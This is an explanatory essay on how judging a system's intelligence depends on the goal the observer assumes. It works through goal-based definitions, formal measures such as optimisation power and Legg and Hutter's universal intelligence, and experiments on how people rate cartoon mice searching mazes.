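# How judgements of intelligence depend on the goals an observer assumes

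## What an observer assumes when calling something intelligent

Intelligence, on most accounts, is how well a person, an animal or a machine achieves goals. Anyone who calls behaviour intelligent or stupid is therefore comparing it with what would have served some goal, and in everyday life the person judging usually supplies that goal. For example, a driver who circles the same block for ten minutes seems lost to an observer who assumes she is heading home, but sensible to one who assumes she is waiting to collect a friend from a building with nowhere to stop outside.

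The observer is whoever judges the behaviour, whether a person, a tester, a scoring program or a theorist. The assumed goal is the one the observer judges the behaviour against, whether or not the system pursues it. The observer judges how well the driver chose from four things: her behaviour (here, the laps of the block), the assumed goal, what she knew, and what else she could have done. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, sums up the usual engineering definition in nearly the same terms: an agent acts rationally when its decisions, given partial information and limited resources, aim to achieve its goals as successfully as possible.

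Each input affects the judgement. Suppose the driver is heading home. Her first lap of the block is reasonable if roadworks have closed her street and she has not heard about them. By the fifth lap, she is being unreasonable if she knows of an open side road. If barriers block every way out, she has no better option than to keep driving round. New facts about her knowledge or options make her look more or less sensible, but a new goal can reverse the judgement. Circling the block is the worst way to get home, but it is about the best way to collect someone when there is nowhere to stop.

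### Why a goal comes into it

The best-known definition of intelligence that mentions goals is from McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "computational part" excludes strength, money and good tools, which also help people achieve goals. McCarthy treated intelligence as a matter of degree and was willing to call some programs "somewhat intelligent". Molina lists similar definitions: James Albus defined intelligence as choosing actions that make success more likely in an uncertain environment, Ben Goertzel as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Ray Kurzweil as making the best use of limited resources.

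McCarthy's sentence fits two readings, which differ in whose goals count. On the first, a system is intelligent if it is good at achieving its own goals, and the observer has to find out what those are. On the second, it is intelligent if it could achieve a wide range of goals, and the observer has to choose the range and imagine the system attempting each one.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical signal), thought McCarthy's definition among the best. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2016) raised a prior question, which is how anyone can tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to. He answered that having a goal is a relation between the system and an observer, a "stance" in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word. A system has a goal for an observer if thinking about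 its outcomes is the most useful way for that observer to understand it, rather than thinking about its mechanisms. A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as keeping the room at a steady temperature, but the engineer who repairs it needs to know about its parts, so for her it has no goal. A weak chess player likewise does well to assume that the computer is trying to checkmate him, while the programmer may predict a simple program better from its code.

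Many people would reject this and say that goals are facts about what goes on inside a system. But even if they are right and there is a fact about where the driver is going, an observer who assumes the wrong destination will misjudge her.

Alan Turing had considered the observer's role much earlier, in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that how far people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little underlying plan in it, they feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. He also described an idealised version of an experiment he had carried out, in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a human who works out each move by following written rules. The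 judge may find it hard to tell which is which, but this difficulty has nothing to do with the goal, since everyone in a chess game knows what it is. Assumptions about goals do matter to Turing's remark about an underlying plan, because an observer cannot see a plan in behaviour without some idea of what the plan is for.

### Policies, utility functions and rewards

A policy represents a system's behaviour as a rule that specifies what the system does in every situation, including situations that never come up. A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better.

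*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives about the smallest possible example. A system begins in a state called "start". Action L takes it to a state called "left" and action R takes it to "right", and it then stays there. The set-up doesn't specify how much left and right are worth. The policy of taking L is the best available if left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and the worst if those values are swapped.

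The same thing happens in problems of any size. Let U be the utility that a policy can expect to bring, given what the system knows, and let "best" and "worst" be the highest and lowest such values among the policies open to it. A simple score for the policy is

(U − worst) / (best − worst),

which runs from 0 to 1. All four inputs are in it: the policy, the goal (as the utility function), the system's knowledge (in what it can expect) and its alternatives (in best and worst). Now put a minus sign in front of every utility, so that the goal becomes its opposite. The old worst is the new best, and a policy that scored s scores 1 − s. A perfect policy for one goal is therefore a hopeless one for the opposite goal. If every available policy does equally well, the fraction has no value, and the goal gives the observer nothing to judge by. Goals do not have to be opposites for the verdict to swing,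 of course. Going home and collecting a friend are both ordinary errands.

In reinforcement learning, the goal usually takes the form of a reward, a number given at each step. For a thermostat, the reward might be one point for every minute the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and the learning program tries to collect as many points as it can. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of one such number. In a conversation on the AI research website AIhub, he said that intelligence requires a goal and that reward is a modern way to formulate it. Somebody still has to choose the rewards, whether or not the hypothesis is true of every goal.

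### Goals, expectations and boundaries

Some people who say that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder mean that the verdict depends on the goal the observer assumes. The LessWrong post illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The post argues that calling such a machine unintelligent because it produces few staples would be a fallacy. Any score based on one fixed utility function can lead observers to make the same mistake about systems that are good at something else.

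The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue instead, in *What is intelligent life?*, that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations, and that people attribute it when someone or something reaches an outcome they did not expect. For example, *Portia* jumping spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and keep to it after the prey has gone out of sight. Discovering this surprises people who thought spiders incapable of it, but the spiders' behaviour has not changed. Surprise also wears off. Now that machines beat grandmasters at chess, people no longer widely see the game as a mark of true intelligence, a shift called the AI effect.

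In the chess example, observers' expectations changed while the goal they assumed stayed the same. Nobody ever doubted that the programs were playing to win, and a good move was just as good for winning after people had grown used to it. In the driver example, someone who learns about the friend revises the verdict because they now assume a different goal, without changing their opinion about how well people drive. Surprise alone is also not enough for a judgement of intelligence. Desmond and Haslam mention Otto, an octopus who shot jets of water at the bright lights near his aquarium and shorted out the electrics. Otto looks clever only to someone who supposes that he wanted the lights off.

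An observer also assumes where the system ends. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, starts from the flexibility of anything that pursues a goal. A self-driving car reaches the car park from wherever it sets out, so many starting states lead to few final ones. In physics this is a fall in entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. Her main example is a gas in two chambers joined by a small door. An imaginary doorkeeper, Maxwell's demon, lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Someone who describes the gas alone can accurately say that it behaves as if it wanted to shrink. But the demon keeps a record of where each molecule was. If each of N molecules could have started on either side, uncertainty about which side they are on falls by N bits, while the demon's memory takes on N bits. An observer who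 draws the boundary around both gas and demon finds no fall in entropy and so, by this test, no goal.

By the same test, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point also has a goal, so the test seems lenient. Samengo concedes that her account requires little of the world and a lot of the observer. The judgement of intelligence depends on where her observer intervenes. Moving the boundary changes whose policy is scored and what options it had, whereas changing the assumed goal leaves the system and its behaviour unchanged.

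### What a system does and what it could do

A strong chess player who lets a child win does badly if the task is to win, but nobody concludes that she cannot play. Her performance is what she achieves on the task, while her capability is what she would achieve if she were trying to do it. An observer can measure performance with a task and a scoring rule. To judge capability, the observer must also suppose that she has the task as her goal, because trying to do a task means having it as a goal.

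A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that a system that deliberately answers wrongly would score as unintelligent on a measure of accuracy. A system that got all of twenty true-or-false questions wrong would receive the lowest possible score. Yet random guessing would produce that result only about once in a million attempts (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), so unless a single misunderstanding explains all the errors, some part of the system very probably tracks the right answers.

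A machine can share the goal that a test assumes and still fail because it lacks knowledge. McCarthy called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, one-sided because a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail if it knows too little about people to imitate them. A machine that knows enough but has no interest in passing for human could produce an equally poor transcript.

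The words "if it were trying" can be hard to apply. A participant in the same LessWrong discussion asked whether a paperclip maximiser can bring about a world with few paperclips, and suggested that as a whole it cannot, since it will always choose paperclips. But if one part of it holds the goal and another works out how to reach goals, the second part might steer towards many different worlds, and an observer can sensibly ask how well. If a system does not divide so neatly, it is much less clear what the same system with a different goal would be.

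### Relative to a goal, and still right or wrong

A judgement that depends on a goal can still be wrong. Molina gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses its route by travel time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. Suppose that one route takes 30 minutes and costs 6 euros in tolls, while another takes 45 minutes and has no tolls. For a passenger who values a minute at 60 cents, the toll road is better, at 24 euros against 27. For a passenger who values a minute at 20 cents, the slower road is better, at 9 euros against 12. The two passengers can disagree about the car's choice without either being wrong. But an observer who assumes a value of 20 cents and still prefers the toll road has made an arithmetic error that anyone can check.

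Molina credits the goal-based view of intelligence with an objective method of evaluation, but also complains that its measure of success changes from task to task. These points are compatible because somebody has to fix the goal before anyone can check whether a system achieves it. Once the goal is fixed, the observer's surprise doesn't matter. For example, people did not expect the program AlphaGo to play move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, but whether the move helped it win can be judged from the game itself.

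The goal an observer assumes also affects how well they can predict the system. Sutton ties having a goal to whether assuming one helps an observer predict and control the system. Samengo points out that describing a gas as "wanting" to shrink will mislead anyone who relies on that description if the demon sometimes stops working. Similarly, an observer who is sure that a driver circling the block is on her way home will keep wrongly expecting her to turn off, until the friend she is waiting for comes out.

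## Formal measures of intelligence and the goal each one assumes

Several researchers have proposed formulas for intelligence that would apply to any system without relying on a judge's impressions. In a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how hard an outcome would be to match by chance. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, does much the same for policies. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) adds up the reward a system can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate. All of these formulas need a goal. Yudkowsky and Kosoy leave the observer to supply it, while Legg and Hutter include goals in the environments, where they are easier to miss.

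A short test is enough to compare formal measures of intelligence. A pupil must answer ten true-or-false questions, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible answer sheets. One sheet has every answer right, one has every answer wrong, and 252 have exactly five right.

### Optimisation power

To calculate optimisation power, the observer ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst according to some goal, then counts how many are at least as good as the one the system reached. The formula is

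optimisation power = log2 (number of all outcomes / number at least as good).

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the system hit a target half the size. Suppose the pupil gets eight answers right. If the goal is high marks, 56 sheets are at least as good (45 with eight right, 10 with nine and 1 with ten). Dividing the 1,024 possible sheets by 56 gives about 18, or 4.2 bits. If the goal is low marks, 1,013 sheets are at least as good, and the same answers are worth 0.02 bits.

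| Right answers | Sheets with that score | Bits for "high marks" | Bits for "low marks" | Bits for "exactly five" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 45 | 4.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every score other than five counts as an equal failure. Depending on the column, a pupil with no right answers has either the worst result on the test or a result that only one answer sheet in 1,024 can match.

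Yudkowsky lists the preference ordering as something the observer must have before starting, though he recognised that the observer might have to infer it. The other input is a measure of how likely each outcome would be if nobody were steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, calls this the default distribution and interprets it as what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Counting all 1,024 sheets equally compares the pupil with someone who tosses a coin for each answer. A teacher might instead compare her with a typical classmate, who has an 80% chance of getting each question right. That classmate scores eight or more about 68% of the time, so eight right answers count for only 0.6 bits.

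Yudkowsky thought that a shift of this kind explains why people say machines show no intelligence. People treat solutions they find obvious as the default, so a program that does worse than the obvious solution looks stupid to them even if it does far better than chance. Changing the default changes the number of bits, but it can't make a worse outcome score higher than a better one, because every sheet at least as good as a nine is also at least as good as an eight. Changing the goal from high marks to low marks, however, reverses the ranking.

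The ranking also determines which parts of the world the observer counts. In Samengo's example, the gas seemed to have a goal only if the observer left out the demon's memory. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world survives, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch but not the photon, so by their ranking the world has become more orderly. Yudkowsky argued that the second law would make optimisation impossible if people did not separate the things they care about from everything else.

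A high number of bits does not prove that anyone was trying. If 1,024 pupils answer by tossing coins, on average one will hand in a perfect sheet, worth 10 bits. A commenter on the post pointed out that a fairly rare outcome can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits probably had another cause. Similarly, if the only pupil who studied would certainly have got all ten right, a sheet with eight right belongs to someone else.

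Another commenter asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach goals that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits a system achieves in one domain. This definition involves a range of goals rather than only one.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

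Kosoy's measure takes a policy and a utility function, and asks how likely a randomly drawn policy would be to do at least as well:

goal-directed intelligence = −log2 (chance that a random policy expects at least as much utility).

Because the measure compares expected utilities, a lucky result does not raise the score. A pupil who answers by tossing coins has an expected mark of five, even on a day when she happens to get eight. Of the 1,024 possible answer sheets, 638 have five or more right answers, so her policy scores 0.7 bits for the goal of high marks. Yudkowsky's formula would give her 4.2 bits for that day's sheet. A pupil who reliably gets eight right scores 4.2 bits on both measures, but only 0.02 bits on both if the observer assumes that she wanted low marks.

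The result again depends on a default, in this case how policies are drawn at random. A natural choice is to favour policies that a short computer program can carry out. "Answer true every time" would then come up much more often than any particular irregular sequence of answers. If every correct answer were "true", a perfect score would amount to well under 10 bits, because many random policies would achieve it.

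The observer still has to choose the utility function. One version of Kosoy's definition also accounts for the utility function's complexity, so that an observer cannot give a policy a high score by writing a goal to fit it afterwards. This rules out some contrived goals, but it does not determine whether the goal is "high marks" or "low marks", which are about equally simple.

### Averaging over every goal

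An observer can't solve the problem of having to pick a goal by averaging over all of them, for a reason that can be proved in a few lines.

Let V(π, U) be the utility that policy π can expect when the goal is the utility function U. The opposite goal is −U. Since the policy leads to the same outcomes whichever goal the observer has in mind,

V(π, −U) = −V(π, U),

and the average of the two is zero. Now take any collection of goals in which each goal has the same weight as its opposite. The goals cancel in pairs, and the total is zero for every policy. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, where s becomes 1 − s for the opposite goal, every policy averages one half. The pupil with eight right answers scores 0.8 for high marks and 0.2 for low marks. The pupil with none right scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, and so does everyone else in the class.

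Bits do not cancel in pairs like this, because the logarithm gives extra weight to the highest-ranked sheets. Averaged over "high marks" and "low marks", a sheet with ten right and a sheet with none right are each worth 5 bits, while a sheet with five right is worth 0.7. This average measures how extreme a sheet is in either direction. But high and low marks are only two of the ways to rank 1,024 sheets. If the observer gives equal weight to every possible ranking, each sheet is equally likely to hold any position, so every sheet averages 1.44 bits. A measure that is neutral between all goals therefore cannot distinguish between sheets.

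The proof assumes that the policy stays the same when the goal changes. Suppose the teacher announces before the test whether high or low marks will count. A pupil who knows the answers and wants to do what the teacher asks can get ten right in one case and ten wrong in the other, scoring 1 both times. A pupil who knows the answers but always gives the right ones averages one half, as does a pupil who tosses coins. So an average over goals can pick out intelligent agents as long as they can find out what the goal is and are willing to act on it.

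### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare people, dogs, flies and chatbots on one scale, so they needed a way to give all of them a goal. Explaining the goal in words would exclude most animals and many machines, and building it into an agent (their word for any system that acts) would limit each agent to a single goal. They used reward instead, much as an animal trainer uses food. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, learning from experience what earns it.

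Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, which the rules limit to at most 1. K(μ), known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a program with a short loop can print it. A long, irregular string of ones and zeros usually has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. These programs run on a reference machine, and choosing that machine is much like choosing a programming language.

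Legg and Hutter defended this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When test-takers have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test, the examiner expects 10. A polynomial with five terms also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, and hardly anyone would call that the intelligent answer. By giving simple environments more weight, Legg and Hutter meant to reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

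The formula has no separate utility function because each environment already contains one. Two tests with identical questions are different environments if one gives a reward of 0.1 for each right answer and the other gives it for each wrong answer. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, since the universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the environment's state, but they made this system part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple. As a result, anyone who assigns weights to environments also assigns weights to goals.

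Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the cancellation because the agent can see its reward. Suppose a pupil knows the answers to all ten questions and learns after each one whether she has received a reward. In the ordinary test, she answers every question correctly and receives ten rewards. In the reversed test, which rewards wrong answers, she gives one right answer, receives nothing, then switches to wrong answers and receives nine rewards. If the maximum score on each test is 1, she averages 0.95 across the two, while a pupil who never changes her answers averages 0.5.

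Seeing the reward would not be enough if the weights were equal. Suppose all 1,024 possible answer keys are equally likely. Whatever the pupil has learned from the first nine questions, half of the remaining keys reward "true" on the tenth and half reward "false". She expects five rewards, however carefully she watches. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which the critic Bruce Edmonds cited as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorems do not apply because their measure does not weight all environments equally. That is a good reply, but it means their measure works only because it favours some goals over others.

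An observer must also choose how to add up rewards over time. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 on every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 on every step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much the observer values late rewards. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a single rate for discounting later rewards by capping the total reward in each environment, so the relative weight of early and late rewards depends on the environment.

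### Able agents that ignore the reward

Legg and Hutter say that an agent acting at random has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent that avoids reward can score lower than a random one, and doing so takes skill. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. Anyone who can build an agent that maximises reward can reverse the rewards it sees and get one that minimises them.

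In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) proved that an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 under a suitable choice of reference machine. They allowed rewards to run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and paired each environment with a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. They then chose a reference machine on which an environment and its mirror image always have programs of the same length, which gives the two equal weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other.

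An agent that plays superb chess regardless of reward would get the same score as an agent that repeats one action forever, because for every environment that rewards winning there is an equally weighted one that rewards losing.

The zero depends on treating each environment and its mirror image alike. Otherwise, a single very short program that gives every agent a reward of 1 could dominate the sum and make every agent's score positive. Alexander and Hutter show how to build this symmetry into a reference machine by making every program begin with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards. Legg and Veness (2011) had already used an opening bit for the same purpose in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they tried to turn the definition into something they could run. Any practical test has to approximate K because nobody can compute it exactly.

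Alexander and Hutter also considered ignoring the minus sign. An agent that consistently collects punishments has a negative score, but an observer could suppose that it wants punishment and call it intelligent. They compared it to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test. They regarded the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid, with the first measuring performance and the second measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other. Ignoring the sign gives the agent that collects punishments a positive score, but the indifferent chess player still scores 0.

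Knowing the sign of an agent's score would be useful, because anyone who found that it was negative could reverse the rewards and make use of the agent's skill. Alexander and Hutter show that for some symmetric reference machines, no computer program can always determine the sign from a description of the agent. Whether a program can do so for at least one symmetric machine is an open question.

Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, but said that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants a machine that does useful work. But it makes Υ measure how well an agent collects reward, and a low score doesn't show whether the agent lacks the capability or isn't interested in reward.

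### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the weights of the goals do too. Suppose the only environments are the ordinary test and the reversed one, and that in some language the reversed test needs an extra 8-bit instruction meaning "not". The ordinary test then has 256 times the weight. A pupil who always answers correctly scores 0.996, and one who always answers wrongly scores 0.004. In another language, rewarding wrong answers might be the basic operation and rewarding right answers might need the extra instruction. The two pupils would then swap scores. A pupil who knows the answers and adjusts to the rewards does well in both languages, scoring over 0.999 in the first and 0.90 in the second.

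Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. They took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a change of thirty bits would alter the weight by a factor of about a billion.

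Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be using AIXI, an imaginary agent that no real computer could run. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the formula's own weighting, so it gets the highest possible score on Υ. They imagined an environment where an agent receives a reward of 0 forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever if it does anything else. They then chose a different weighting that puts, say, 99% of the total on this environment. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

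One can also leave the test alone and change the weighting that AIXI uses to make decisions. Leike and Hutter take any policy that a computer can follow and give AIXI a strong initial belief that departing from it leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects a little reward from doing so, and never discovers that the belief is false. If the policy is bad, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Changing the test's weighting instead can bring any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

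They also constructed a reference machine on which every policy scores the same, provided that the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps. The machine scrambles the agent's actions at random before they take effect, so no choice does better than any other. The pupil who faced 1,024 equally likely answer keys was in the same position.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, contrasts this with prediction, where the choice of machine does much less harm. When a program predicts a sequence of digits, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The program sees the true digit after every guess, so it eventually corrects a bad initial belief. An agent sees the results of only the actions it takes, so if it avoids an action it believes is dangerous, it may never learn that the action is safe.

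These constructions are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind the scrambling and the false belief unnatural. Their results rule out a purely mathematical ranking that holds whichever machine the observer picks. They do not show that two sensible programming languages would disagree about whether a dog is more intelligent than a fly, and Legg and Hutter could still be right to expect that simple machines would mostly agree. But somebody has to say which machines are natural, and so far nobody has found a way to do that without relying on an earlier choice. One suggestion is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, but both the paper and the thesis note that someone then has to choose the standard machine.

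Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on environments at or below 100. An agent could therefore score very well by handling simple tasks perfectly, even if it failed at everything complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Even someone who accepts the razor as advice about what to believe could reject this use of it, because the claim that simple explanations are more often true does not imply that success at simply stated goals shows more intelligence.

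### Intelligence as the capacity to serve any goal

A defender of objective intelligence might object that intelligence is the general capacity to serve whatever goal one is given. A pupil who can get ten answers right when asked for high marks and none right when asked for low marks has more of this capacity than a pupil who can do only one of these, and the observer doesn't have to decide which goal either pupil really has.

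Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue is far better at chess, but the basic program ranks higher because it can learn something in almost any environment. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it. An observer who assumed that winning at standard chess was the only goal would miss this difference.

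If an agent does well at a thousand varied goals when asked, it will not look stupid when an observer changes their mind about which of them matters most. A verdict of intelligence therefore need not be a verdict about only one goal.

But no agent can serve every possible goal, so the observer still has to decide which successes make up for which failures. Leike and Hutter proved that the observer can't avoid this weighing by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When that comparison covers all the environments a computer could simulate, it never ranks any agent above any other. Their proof uses "buddy environments". For any two agents that behave differently at some point, one environment leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 for any other choice.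 The second agent does worse there, so it cannot rank above the first. Another environment rewards the second agent's choice in the same way, so the first cannot rank above the second either.

Alexander and Hutter suggest accepting the need for weights and making use of it. An observer who wants to measure chess intelligence could choose a reference machine on which environments related to chess have the shortest programs, and someone with other interests could choose a different machine. This makes the observer's choice of goals explicit. Two observers can then measure the same agents correctly but rank them differently, because one cares more about chess and the other about finding food, for example.

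The phrase "whatever goal one is given" also assumes that the agent takes up the goal. For Legg and Hutter, that means wanting the reward, and food that motivates a hungry rat may not motivate one that has just eaten. They saw a related difficulty in animal tests, where a poor result may mean that the animal couldn't solve the problem or that it never learned what the problem was. Plain-language instructions would explain the problem to an agent that understands them, but wouldn't make it want the reward. A pupil who is told that low marks will win a prize might understand this and still give the right answers because she doesn't want the prize.

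## How people judge the intelligence of others

People judge one another's intelligence quickly and without formulas. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) tested whether these judgements nevertheless follow a calculation in *Outcome or Strategy?*. They showed people films of a cartoon mouse looking for a treat in a maze and asked how intelligent each mouse was. A mouse can find the treat quickly by searching well or by being lucky, and they designed the films to separate the two. Kryven's doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence* (2018), extended the work to five experiments, some of which also measured how well people searched mazes themselves.

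### The maze task

Participants see the maze from above, as a grid of squares with corridors and rooms. The mouse knows the layout but not where the treat is, and it cannot see through walls. Squares it has not yet seen are dark, and each is equally likely to hide the treat. Participants read all this in the instructions, and also that the mouse wants to reach the treat as quickly as possible. After each film they rate the mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

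A computer program controlled the mice. Some always took the best step given what they had seen so far. Others sometimes took a slightly worse step, or forgot which squares they had already checked. The experimenters made some mice lucky by giving them a correct hunch about where the treat was. A few mice wandered almost at random. Luck affected even the best searchers, who sometimes found the treat in the first room they tried and sometimes in the last.

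### From a film to a rating

The model in these studies starts with the goal (the treat) and a penalty for every step. The observer then works out what a good search would look like, given only what the mouse could know. In an example from Kryven's thesis, a small maze has 20 floor squares, so each has a 5% chance of hiding the treat. From the top left corner, the mouse can see down a corridor to the east and one to the south. The treat is in neither, which leaves ten unseen squares with a 10% chance each.

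The observer values a direction by adding up the chances of finding the treat that way, reducing each chance by 30% for every step needed to get there. A square three steps away with a 0.1 chance of holding the treat contributes 0.7³ × 0.1, or about 0.034. The totals are 0.148 for east and 0.093 for south, so a mouse that plans well goes east.

The model also allows for mistakes. The chance of each action is proportional to exp(value / τ), where a higher τ (tau) means a more careless mouse. When τ is 0.01, the mouse in the example goes south about once in 250 times. When τ is 0.1, it goes south more than a third of the time. A single step south is therefore about 90 times as likely from the careless mouse as from the careful one. The observer combines the evidence from every step in the film, and also considers whether the mouse is forgetful or acting on a hunch. The rating depends on how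 well a mouse of the most likely kind would do across many mazes. Like Kosoy's measure, it reflects what a way of behaving can be expected to achieve, so one lucky find has little effect.

Ordinary people can find the model's best plan. When about a hundred people searched 12 mazes themselves, the most common route in each maze was the model's best route, although individuals took it only 45% of the time.

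Judgements of the mouse's intelligence depend on what observers assume it knows. A mouse that goes south may be careless, or it may have a hunch that the treat is in the bottom left corner, and Kryven notes that the two often look alike. Raters judged forgetful mice harshly, even though people often go back to places they have already searched. Kryven's explanation is that raters could see which squares were already clear and probably assumed the mouse could too.

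### Good plans and lucky finds

In the first experiment, 12 volunteers at the University of Waterloo each watched 30 films. They rated the mice that planned best 4.7 on average when the mice were lucky and 4.6 when they were unlucky. Mice that found the treat through a lucky hunch averaged 3.9, and those that wandered almost at random averaged 1.6. The ratings correlated more strongly with the model's ranking of the mice (0.73) than with the number of steps (−0.42) or return visits to the same square (−0.49).

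Twelve people is a small sample, and a second experiment with 30 people recruited online gave a less clear result. They watched 40 films, about half of which stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. Kryven and colleagues grouped the raters by how closely their scores followed the quality of the search, the number of steps and the number of return visits. Two groups fitted the data best. The larger group, with 19 people, gave higher scores for good planning, and the rest gave higher scores for good outcomes.

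| What the film shows | Planning group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Best plan, unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Lucky hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Some careless steps | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Good choice, film stops early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice, film stops early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Nearly random | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome and planning groups differed by more than a point in their ratings of the unlucky mouse with the best plan, although everyone knew what the mouse wanted and what it could see. People can therefore agree on a goal and still disagree about intelligence. When a film stopped early, the outcome group had no outcome to judge and rated good and poor choices about equally. The planning group rated the good choices higher, but by only 0.3 points.

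People's explanations of their ratings matched this division between planning and outcomes. One person looked at whether the mouse had "checked every nook and cranny", while another went by how long it took to find the treat. Two independent readers sorted the 30 explanations into these two types and agreed on 27, of which 19 were about planning and 8 about outcomes. The ratings of all eight people who wrote about outcomes also placed them in the outcome group.

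Kryven and colleagues suggest that a lucky mouse may have been rated 4.9 because some raters credited it with a hidden skill, such as a good sense of smell. Those raters would still have been judging how well the mouse chose, but assuming that it knew more than the instructions stated. Another possibility is that people believe the world is fair, so whoever does well must deserve it. A participant in a later experiment admitted that "we all like lucky winners!" despite mostly rating efficiency.

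### Planning skill and cognitive reflection

Judging a plan takes more work than counting steps, so people who find planning hard may rely on the outcome. To test this, Kryven had 94 people search 12 mazes and then rate replays of other people's searches. The more often someone had taken the best step in their own mazes, the more sharply they distinguished good searches from poor ones (a correlation of 0.54). When asked how they had decided, 55 described judging efficiency, 33 described judging outcomes, and six gave mixed answers.

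This time the difference between the groups was smaller. The people who said they judged outcomes gave high ratings to poor searches that were lucky, but also to well-planned searches that were unlucky. Practice at solving mazes may have taught them to recognise a good plan, but Kryven did not test this with a comparison group that rated the films without practising. Individual ratings also fell along a continuum, which suggests that most people give some weight to both planning and outcome.

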